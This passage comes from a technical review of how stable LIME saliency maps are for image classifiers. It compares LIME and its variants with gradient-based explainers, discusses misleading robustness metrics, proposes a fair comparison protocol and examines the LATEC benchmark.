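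Dropping superpixels can also turn a flat map into a binary one. Suppose a classifier needs ten superpixels, each with a coefficient of 0.002, and SLICE drops five because noise changes the signs of their coefficients. Those five stay visible in every masked image, so the classifier's response depends only on the other five, whose coefficients rise to 0.063. The map would clearly mark only five of the ten equally important superpixels.

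Bora and colleagues also report that SLICE describes the classifier more accurately than LIME. Their main test blurs the superpixels in order of importance, using the same kind of blur as SLICE, and records how the probability changes. The median advantage over LIME was between 0.001 and 0.01.

Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'*, repeated the experiments and added photographs from a third data set, MS COCO. They confirmed the gain in consistency but not the claim of greater accuracy, because LIME's maps often overlapped more with the objects in the pictures than SLICE's did. As with the blood-cell pictures, though, such overlap doesn't prove accuracy. They also proposed GRID-LIME, which uses a grid, and reported that it is more stable than LIME while keeping LIME's efficiency.

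### Reviews and newer tools

It is hard to tell which of these methods works best. *Which LIME should I trust?* lists 48 variants and related methods, of which 20 address stability. It found no available code for half of the work it covers. Many papers compare their method only with standard LIME, and those that include another variant often choose S-LIME or BayLIME because their code is available. The survey also notes that users often can't tell which part of the process made an explanation unstable. A new variant that changes the fill, the masks and the fit together may improve the final score without showing which part caused the instability.

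In *Vivifying LIME*, Rhee, Lee and colleagues (2026) present LIMEVis, an interactive tool that displays LIME results for several images at once and lets users edit them. They used it to find features that a classifier seems to rely on across images and to see which segments influence its decision. They report in their summary no test of agreement between seeds. Editing segments by hand is still a useful way to check a suspicious region, provided the user also tries more than one fill.

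### Reporting that LIME found no usable explanation

Sometimes none of these changes produces a usable map. The right result is then a statement that LIME found no usable explanation, in any of these cases:

- After more masks and a second fill, no average coefficient is clearly larger than its random error.
- Two reasonable fills mark different regions, and nothing about the classifier favours one of them.
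- The surrogate predicts the responses to new masks no better than their average does.

"Clearly larger" needs a strict limit, because a map has many coefficients. With 60 superpixels and no real effects, about three averages would exceed twice their standard error by chance. If the standard error is pooled across all superpixels, a limit of 3.5 standard errors reduces the chance of falsely marking even one superpixel to about 3%. Before looking at the maps, the user should choose this limit and the settings to try. Otherwise the user can easily keep changing settings until the noise forms a plausible picture.

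A flat map with a good fit is a usable explanation if the responses fall steadily as masks hide more of the image and the fill has passed its check. The map can also be empty because regions are interchangeable, while the response plot still supports the conclusion that the classifier doesn't depend on any single region.

Software needs an option to return no map. In one of SLICE's 200 combinations of image and classifier, no superpixel had a stable sign. In such a case, SLICE keeps all the superpixels and returns a map anyway. A short report would be more useful, for example: "LIME found no region with a reliable effect on the score for 'dog'. We used 60 superpixels, mean-colour and black fills, and ten runs of 4,000 masks with each fill. The largest average coefficient was 0.004, with a standard error of 0.002."

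## Comparing perturbation-based and gradient-based maps fairly

LIME measures how a classifier's score changes when large parts of a picture are removed, while a gradient measures how fast the score changes when the pixels change very slightly. A LIME map and a gradient map of the same picture can therefore disagree without either being wrong. A comparison of their stability is only meaningful if it doesn't favour one method.

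### Three kinds of gradient map

The plain gradient map gives each pixel u the derivative of the score f at the picture x:

$$g_u(x)=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_u}$$

SmoothGrad averages this over n noisy copies of the picture, where each ε_i is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ:

$$SG(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_i)$$

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual reason for averaging slopes. The slope may fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, so the slope at a single point means less than the average slope around it.

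Integrated gradients uses a reference picture r, such as a black one, and averages the gradient along the straight line from r to x:

$$IG_u(x)=(x_u-r_u)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(r+\alpha(x-r))}{\partial x_u}\,d\alpha$$

The values for all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(r). The reference plays the same role as LIME's fill and has the same weakness. If the reference is black, a black pixel always gets a value of zero.

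A small example shows how much these maps can differ. Suppose a picture has two patches with brightness v₁ and v₂, each equal to 1 in the original and 0 when the patch is painted black. A two-class classifier computes the raw score z = −4 + 8v₁ + 4v₂ and converts it into the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For the original picture, z is 8 and p is 0.9997.

| Explainer | Patches 1 and 2, explaining the probability | Patches 1 and 2, explaining the raw score |
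|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.0027, 0.0013 | 8, 4 |
| SmoothGrad (σ = 0.25) | 0.025, 0.013 | 8, 4 |
| Integrated gradients (black reference) | 0.65, 0.33 | 8, 4 |
| LIME (all four masks, equal weights, no penalty) | 0.73, 0.25 | 8, 4 |
| Occlusion | 0.50, 0.02 | 8, 4 |

All five explainers give matching results for the raw score because that score is linear in the brightness. For the probability, LIME's value for patch 1 is about 270 times the plain gradient.

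### Why gradients of a probability vanish

The plain gradient is so small because the probability is close to 1, where it can hardly rise any further. For two classes,

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla z$$

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.0099 at p = 0.99 and 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. An edit that raises the probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 therefore shrinks the gradient map about 99-fold, even if the gradient of the raw score stays the same. Gradient maps can also be practically empty when the classifier is most confident.

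Readers may not notice, because plotting tools that stretch each map over the full colour range make the two maps look identical. Rounding can make the problem visible. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, found that storing their maps with 32 bits per number instead of 64 set some of them entirely to zero.

Garreau and Mardaoui show the same saturation in a real network, Inception v3. Its prediction was almost constant over stretches of the line from a photograph to its mean-colour version. A gradient taken there gives essentially no information about the rest of the line. LIME is less affected because its half-hidden pictures usually have less extreme probabilities.

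### When LIME resembles integrated gradients

Garreau and Mardaoui derived the link between the two methods from a linear model, whose score is the sum of λ_u x_u over all pixels. With a large enough sample, LIME's coefficient for superpixel j is

$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in j}\lambda_u\,(x_u-r_u)$$

where r is the picture with every superpixel filled. Hiding superpixel j lowers the score by exactly this amount, whatever else the mask hides, so the kernel width has no effect. Integrated gradients gives the same sum, because the gradient of a linear model is λ_u everywhere.

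For other models, Garreau and Mardaoui replaced the classifier with a linear approximation based on its average gradient between r and x. A superpixel's predicted coefficient is the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. They tested this prediction on 1,000 small CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 photographs from an ImageNet competition, using 20 gradient steps and LIME's default 1,000 masks. The table gives the Jaccard index between the superpixels with the largest positive values under each method.

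| Images | Model | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | one hidden layer | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 layers | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 layers | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Photographs | MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Photographs | DenseNet121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Photographs | Inception v3 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

The photographs had about 60 superpixels on average, so two random choices of five would have an index of about 0.05. The 0.35 for Inception v3 is far above that, but it means the two methods share only two or three of their top five superpixels. Some of the disagreement may come from LIME's random masks, since two LIME runs don't always mark the same five superpixels.

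Even where the rankings matched, the values were quite different. Garreau and Mardaoui give smoothness as the condition for resemblance, but the methods can produce very different values even for a perfectly smooth model. Suppose the score is the product of the brightness of ten patches, all equal to 1 in the original image, and black is both the fill and the reference. Integrated gradients gives each patch 0.1, LIME gives each about 0.002, and the plain gradient and occlusion both give 1. All four methods pick out the same ten patches, but a reader who judged the maps on one colour scale would call the LIME map empty. For the values to match closely, the model must be nearly linear between the image and the fill.

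The link disappears when the model isn't smooth. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, changes its output in jumps and has a gradient of zero between them, so integrated gradients returns an empty map for every picture, even when LIME finds clear effects. Garreau and Mardaoui didn't test how well the summed gradients explain a classifier, so the overlap doesn't show that either map is right.

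### When a variant of LIME equals SmoothGrad

The result of Agarwal and colleagues is exact, but it applies to a different version of LIME. Their C-LIME (the C stands for continuous) adds Gaussian noise to the input, records the responses and fits a linear model to them. Agarwal and colleagues prove that with an unlimited number of samples, C-LIME and SmoothGrad return the same explanation for the same noise:

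$$SG(x)=\text{C-LIME}(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(a, f(a)\big)$$

Here a is a noisy copy of x, and the covariance measures how strongly each feature of the copy varies with the response. For example, with a single feature and f(x) = x², the average slope around x is 2x because positive and negative noise cancel, and the best-fitting line through the noisy points also has slope 2x.

C-LIME differs from ordinary LIME for images in four ways.

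| | C-LIME | LIME for images |
|---|---|---|
| Features | numerical values, such as pixels | visible or hidden superpixels |
| Samples | Gaussian noise centred on the picture | masks that hide about half the picture |
| Sample weights | all equal | lower when a mask hides more |
| Penalty | none | ridge |

At LIME's default settings, the features and samples matter, but the weights and penalty hardly do. In the two-patch example, C-LIME would return SmoothGrad's values of 0.025 and 0.013, while ordinary LIME returns 0.73 and 0.25. GLIME-Gauss, the LIME variant that adds noise without hiding anything, comes much closer than ordinary LIME to meeting the conditions.

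Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but their proof relies on Stein's lemma, which doesn't hold for a function with jumps. For example, a classifier that switches from 0 to 1 when a pixel crosses a threshold has zero gradient on both sides, so SmoothGrad returns zero. But C-LIME, applied to a picture exactly at the threshold, fits a line with slope about 0.40/σ.

The two methods also need very different numbers of samples. The number that Agarwal and colleagues give as sufficient grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, but somewhat faster than the number of features for C-LIME. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 pixel values, and a least-squares fit without a penalty needs at least that many samples to determine a slope for each, whereas SmoothGrad gets a slope for every pixel value from each noisy copy. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments,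 which included online shopping and finance data, SmoothGrad also became stable with fewer samples than C-LIME.

### What keeps each kind of map stable

With fixed regions and a suitable fill, removal-based maps change slowly if the model's output changes slowly. Lin and colleagues point out that the corresponding guarantee for gradient maps requires the gradient to change slowly. A model can meet either condition without meeting the other.

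A one-pixel model with the score f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(1000x) is almost linear, but its slope, 1 + cos(1000x), can fall from 2 to 0 when x changes by about 0.003. The same edit changes the removal score, which is the drop in f when the pixel is set to zero, by only about 0.003. The opposite happens with f(x) = 100x, where the gradient is 100 everywhere but an edit of 0.01 changes the removal score by 1.

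Many image classifiers use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers inside the network with zero. The network's output is therefore made of flat pieces, and its gradient jumps where they meet. The output itself can still change slowly, so the removal guarantee may apply where the guarantee for plain gradients doesn't.

SmoothGrad narrows this difference. With unlimited noisy copies, its map changes at a bounded rate whenever the size of the model's gradient is bounded by some G, which is essentially the condition that removal methods need. In the wavy example, noise with σ = 0.01 averages out the ripple and leaves a slope of 1. Increasing σ makes the map more stable but less local.

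Agarwal and colleagues give the limit on that rate as G/(2σ), which appears to be too small. For the function |x|, rounded very slightly at zero, G is 1, but SmoothGrad changes at a rate of about 0.80/σ near zero. A limit of G/σ would be safe. The correction doesn't affect their main point, because the limit still depends only on G and σ, not on the number of pixels.

Weight decay made Lin and colleagues' removal-based maps more stable, and earlier work that they cite reports that it does the same for gradient maps. It limits how fast both the output and the gradient change.

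### Evidence against gradient maps

LIME looked the most fragile in the 2018 noise results, but gradient maps have also failed serious tests. Ghorbani and colleagues edited images in ways that changed the gradient map but not the prediction. Such edits are often possible because a small edit δ changes the score by about g · δ, where g is the gradient, and changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Choosing δ at right angles to g can therefore leave the score almost unchanged while changing the gradient.

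For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 50x₂². At x₂ = 0, the gradient is (1, 0), so only the first pixel seems to matter. Raising x₂ to 0.01 increases the score by only 0.005, but the gradient becomes (1, 1), so both pixels seem equally important. A photograph has over a hundred thousand pixel values, so there are many more directions in which to search for such an edit.

Settings matter for gradient methods too. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found that many explainers are highly sensitive to ordinary settings, including the random seed, and noted that averaging accuracy scores over a data set can hide this. In the two-patch example, reducing SmoothGrad's noise from 0.25 to 0.1 lowers the value for patch 1 from 0.025 to 0.004. Klein and colleagues found that adding SmoothGrad to other gradient methods did not substantially improve robustness or faithfulness (how well a map follows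 the model's behaviour), though it made the maps more localised.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced a different test, which checks whether a map depends on the model at all. The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and recomputes the map each time. If the map still looks the same once all the weights are random, it can't be describing what the network learned.

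Lin and colleagues ran this test on removal-based explainers and several gradient-based ones. On a wine quality data set, the removal-based explanations had almost no correlation with the originals once the whole network was random, while integrated gradients and gradient × input still had correlations of around 0.5. On MNIST digits, their correlations fell only slightly. Results were similar for the larger networks used on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class part of ImageNet.

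One likely reason is that both methods multiply the gradient by pixel values. If the image is a white digit on black and the reference is also black, the background values are zero for any network, so the outline of the digit remains visible in the map. This would matter most when a comparison ignores the signs of the values.

The result is good evidence for removal methods but weaker evidence for ordinary image LIME. Lin and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet pictures include occlusion, RISE and Shapley values but not LIME. On MNIST, they used a fixed grid and 10,000 random feature sets, ten times LIME's default number of masks. A noisy explainer would also wrongly pass the test, because random maps don't correlate with anything. Lin and colleagues guarded against this by computing the intact network's explanations twice and comparing them.

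Deliberate tampering can defeat both gradient-based and perturbation-based explainers. Lin and colleagues cite researchers who altered networks to produce almost any gradient map they wanted, and others who hid a model's reliance on sensitive features from LIME and SHAP.

### How robustness scores mislead

An explainer that ignored the classifier and returned the same grey square for every picture would get a perfect robustness score, because its local Lipschitz estimate would be zero. Lin and colleagues make the same point about their own theory, in which a method that multiplies every response by zero is the most robust but useless.

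The raw ratio of map change to picture change also depends on the units of the map. In the two-patch example, the LIME map for the probability has a length of 0.77 and the plain gradient map has a length of 0.003. If an edit of size 0.1 changes both maps by 10%, the ratio is 0.77 for LIME and 0.003 for the gradient. LIME then looks about 260 times less stable, although both maps changed by the same proportion.

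LIME also usually gives every pixel in a superpixel the full coefficient, while integrated gradients divides the effect among the pixels. If a region of 100 pixels has an effect of 0.6, LIME gives each pixel 0.6 and integrated gradients gives each about 0.006. The Euclidean length of the map over this region is then 6 for LIME and about 0.06 for integrated gradients. This factor of 100 comes only from how the two methods assign the same effect to pixels.

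Binary maps are also at a disadvantage because whole regions switch on or off when two nearly tied coefficients swap order. A stability score based on searching for the largest change will capture this jump, but an average over a few random edits may miss it and make the map look perfectly stable.

Dividing each change by the size of the map removes the units, but it makes even a negligible change to a nearly empty map look large. Correlations are undefined if a map is constant, which left missing points in some of Lin and colleagues' plots. Rank correlations also give meaningless differences in a flat map as much weight as real ones.

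### A protocol for a fair comparison

The following steps remove most of these problems.

1. Explain the same output with every method. The raw score avoids vanishing gradients. If users will see a probability, it is worth repeating the comparison with the probability and reporting both.
2. Divide the original picture into regions once, and use them for every method and every edited copy. For integrated gradients, set the reference to LIME's fill and add up the signed values in each region. For plain gradients and SmoothGrad, multiply each value by x_u − r_u before adding. Compare one number per region, not pictures.
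3. Use at least ten seeds for every method that draws random numbers, including SmoothGrad. State how many times each method ran the model, since LIME may use 1,000 masks where integrated gradients uses 20 gradients.
4. Measure the effect of a new seed and the effect of the edit separately, as when looking for the cause of a changed LIME map.
5. Put the changes on a common scale by dividing them by the typical difference between the maps of two unrelated pictures. This requires regions that mean the same in both pictures, such as the squares of a fixed grid.
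6. Check that the maps are informative. They should differ between pictures by more than they do between seeds, and they should change when the network's weights become random.
7. Test faithfulness with fills that none of the methods used.

For step 5, the measure is

$$I=\frac{\Delta_{\text{edit}}}{\Delta_{\text{other}}}$$

where Δ_edit is the root-mean-square difference between the maps of the original and the edited picture, and Δ_other is the same difference for unrelated pictures. A value of 0 means the edit had no effect, and a value of 1 means it changed the map as much as a completely different picture would. The numbers in this table are invented.

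| Map | New seed | Edited picture, same seed | Unrelated picture | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.10 |
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | 0.40 |
| Constant map | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

LIME is 50 times less stable than the plain gradient when measured by raw change, but four times more stable when that change is divided by how much each map normally varies. The constant map no longer gets a perfect score, because zero divided by zero is undefined. The seed column still matters, because a user who ran LIME only once on each picture would mostly see the effect of the seed.

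Step 7 is the hardest to get right because almost every faithfulness test resembles one of the explainers. A test that paints regions black favors LIME with a black fill, which was fitted on nearly the same images, and gives some of the same advantage to integrated gradients with a black reference. A test that adds very small noise measures the same thing as a plain gradient. It is best to run both kinds, with at least two fills for the first, and to report the results separately instead of averaging them. Testing on a classifier with a planted trigger, as in the BayLIME tests, is better still because it needs no fill.

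Researchers should also choose their measures before they see the results. *Which LIME should I trust?* describes a common problem in work on LIME, where researchers choose metrics that confirm their paper's stated contributions.

### LIME's ranking in a large benchmark

LATEC, a benchmark by Klein and colleagues, is one of the largest comparisons that include LIME. It tests 17 explainers with 20 measures, of which 11 assess faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity. For images, it uses ImageNet, retina scans and satellite photographs, each with two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The scores come from 50 examples per data set, and the benchmark converts them to ranks because the raw scores have no common meaning.

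The table ranks methods from 1 (best) to 17 (worst). On images, LIME's median rank for faithfulness was 16, compared with 15 for KernelSHAP, 11 for the plain gradient and 10 for occlusion. The robustness ranks vary more between measures.

| Explainer | Local Lipschitz estimate | Maximum sensitivity | Continuity | Three relative measures | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 4.2 |
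| Plain gradient | 7 | 8 | 9 | 3, 3, 3 | 5.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 13 | 11, 12, 12 | 8.3 |
| Occlusion | 15 | 14 | 2 | 8, 7, 8 | 9.0 |
| LIME | 16 | 16 | 4 | 17, 17, 17 | 14.5 |
| KernelSHAP | 17 | 17 | 5 | 16, 16, 16 | 14.5 |

(Expected gradients is a version of integrated gradients that averages over many references. The relative measures compare the change in the map with the change in the input, the output or the network's internal values.)

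The measures disagree on which family is more stable. On the local Lipschitz estimate, integrated gradients ranks first and LIME 16th, but on continuity LIME ranks fourth and integrated gradients 13th. A paper that used only one measure could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on which it chose. Klein and colleagues designed LATEC to expose this risk. For occlusion and some other methods, the measures agreed significantly better than random rankings in only about 27% of cases.

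LIME's settings are a more serious problem for the comparison. The benchmark used 10 samples per map for LIME and KernelSHAP, a hundredth of the LIME package's default. Expected gradients used 40 samples, integrated gradients used 30 steps, and occlusion, with a 50-pixel window moved 25 pixels at a time, needs about 64 positions for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Ten responses can't determine the coefficients of 50 superpixels. Even with only a few regions, if the responses had an unexplained standard deviation of 0.1, each coefficient would have a random error of about 0.06 with 10 masks, compared with 0.006 with 1,000.

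LIME therefore probably ranks low for robustness partly because of seed noise. Occlusion, which also hides regions but draws no random masks, ranks seventh or eighth on the relative measures where LIME is last. But occlusion does almost as badly as LIME on the local Lipschitz estimate and maximum sensitivity, so random masks probably don't fully explain LIME's scores on those two measures. The size and layout of the maps could contribute, as could real sensitivity to the edits.

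Klein and colleagues chose the settings by inspecting maps for five examples per data set. They also tested whether reasonable changes to the settings would alter the rankings, but only for the five highest-ranked explainers, so the test doesn't show where LIME would rank with 1,000 masks.

Results on other kinds of data suggest that LIME's faithfulness depends strongly on the input. On point clouds, which describe a three-dimensional object as a set of points, LIME had the best average faithfulness rank of 14 explainers, again with 10 samples, but it still ranked last for robustness. Klein and colleagues advise against LIME and KernelSHAP for high-dimensional data, partly because tuning the choice of regions takes so long. Their benchmark supports that advice for LIME with very few masks, but a fair ranking of LIME on photographs would need a run with enough masks and a seed-only control.
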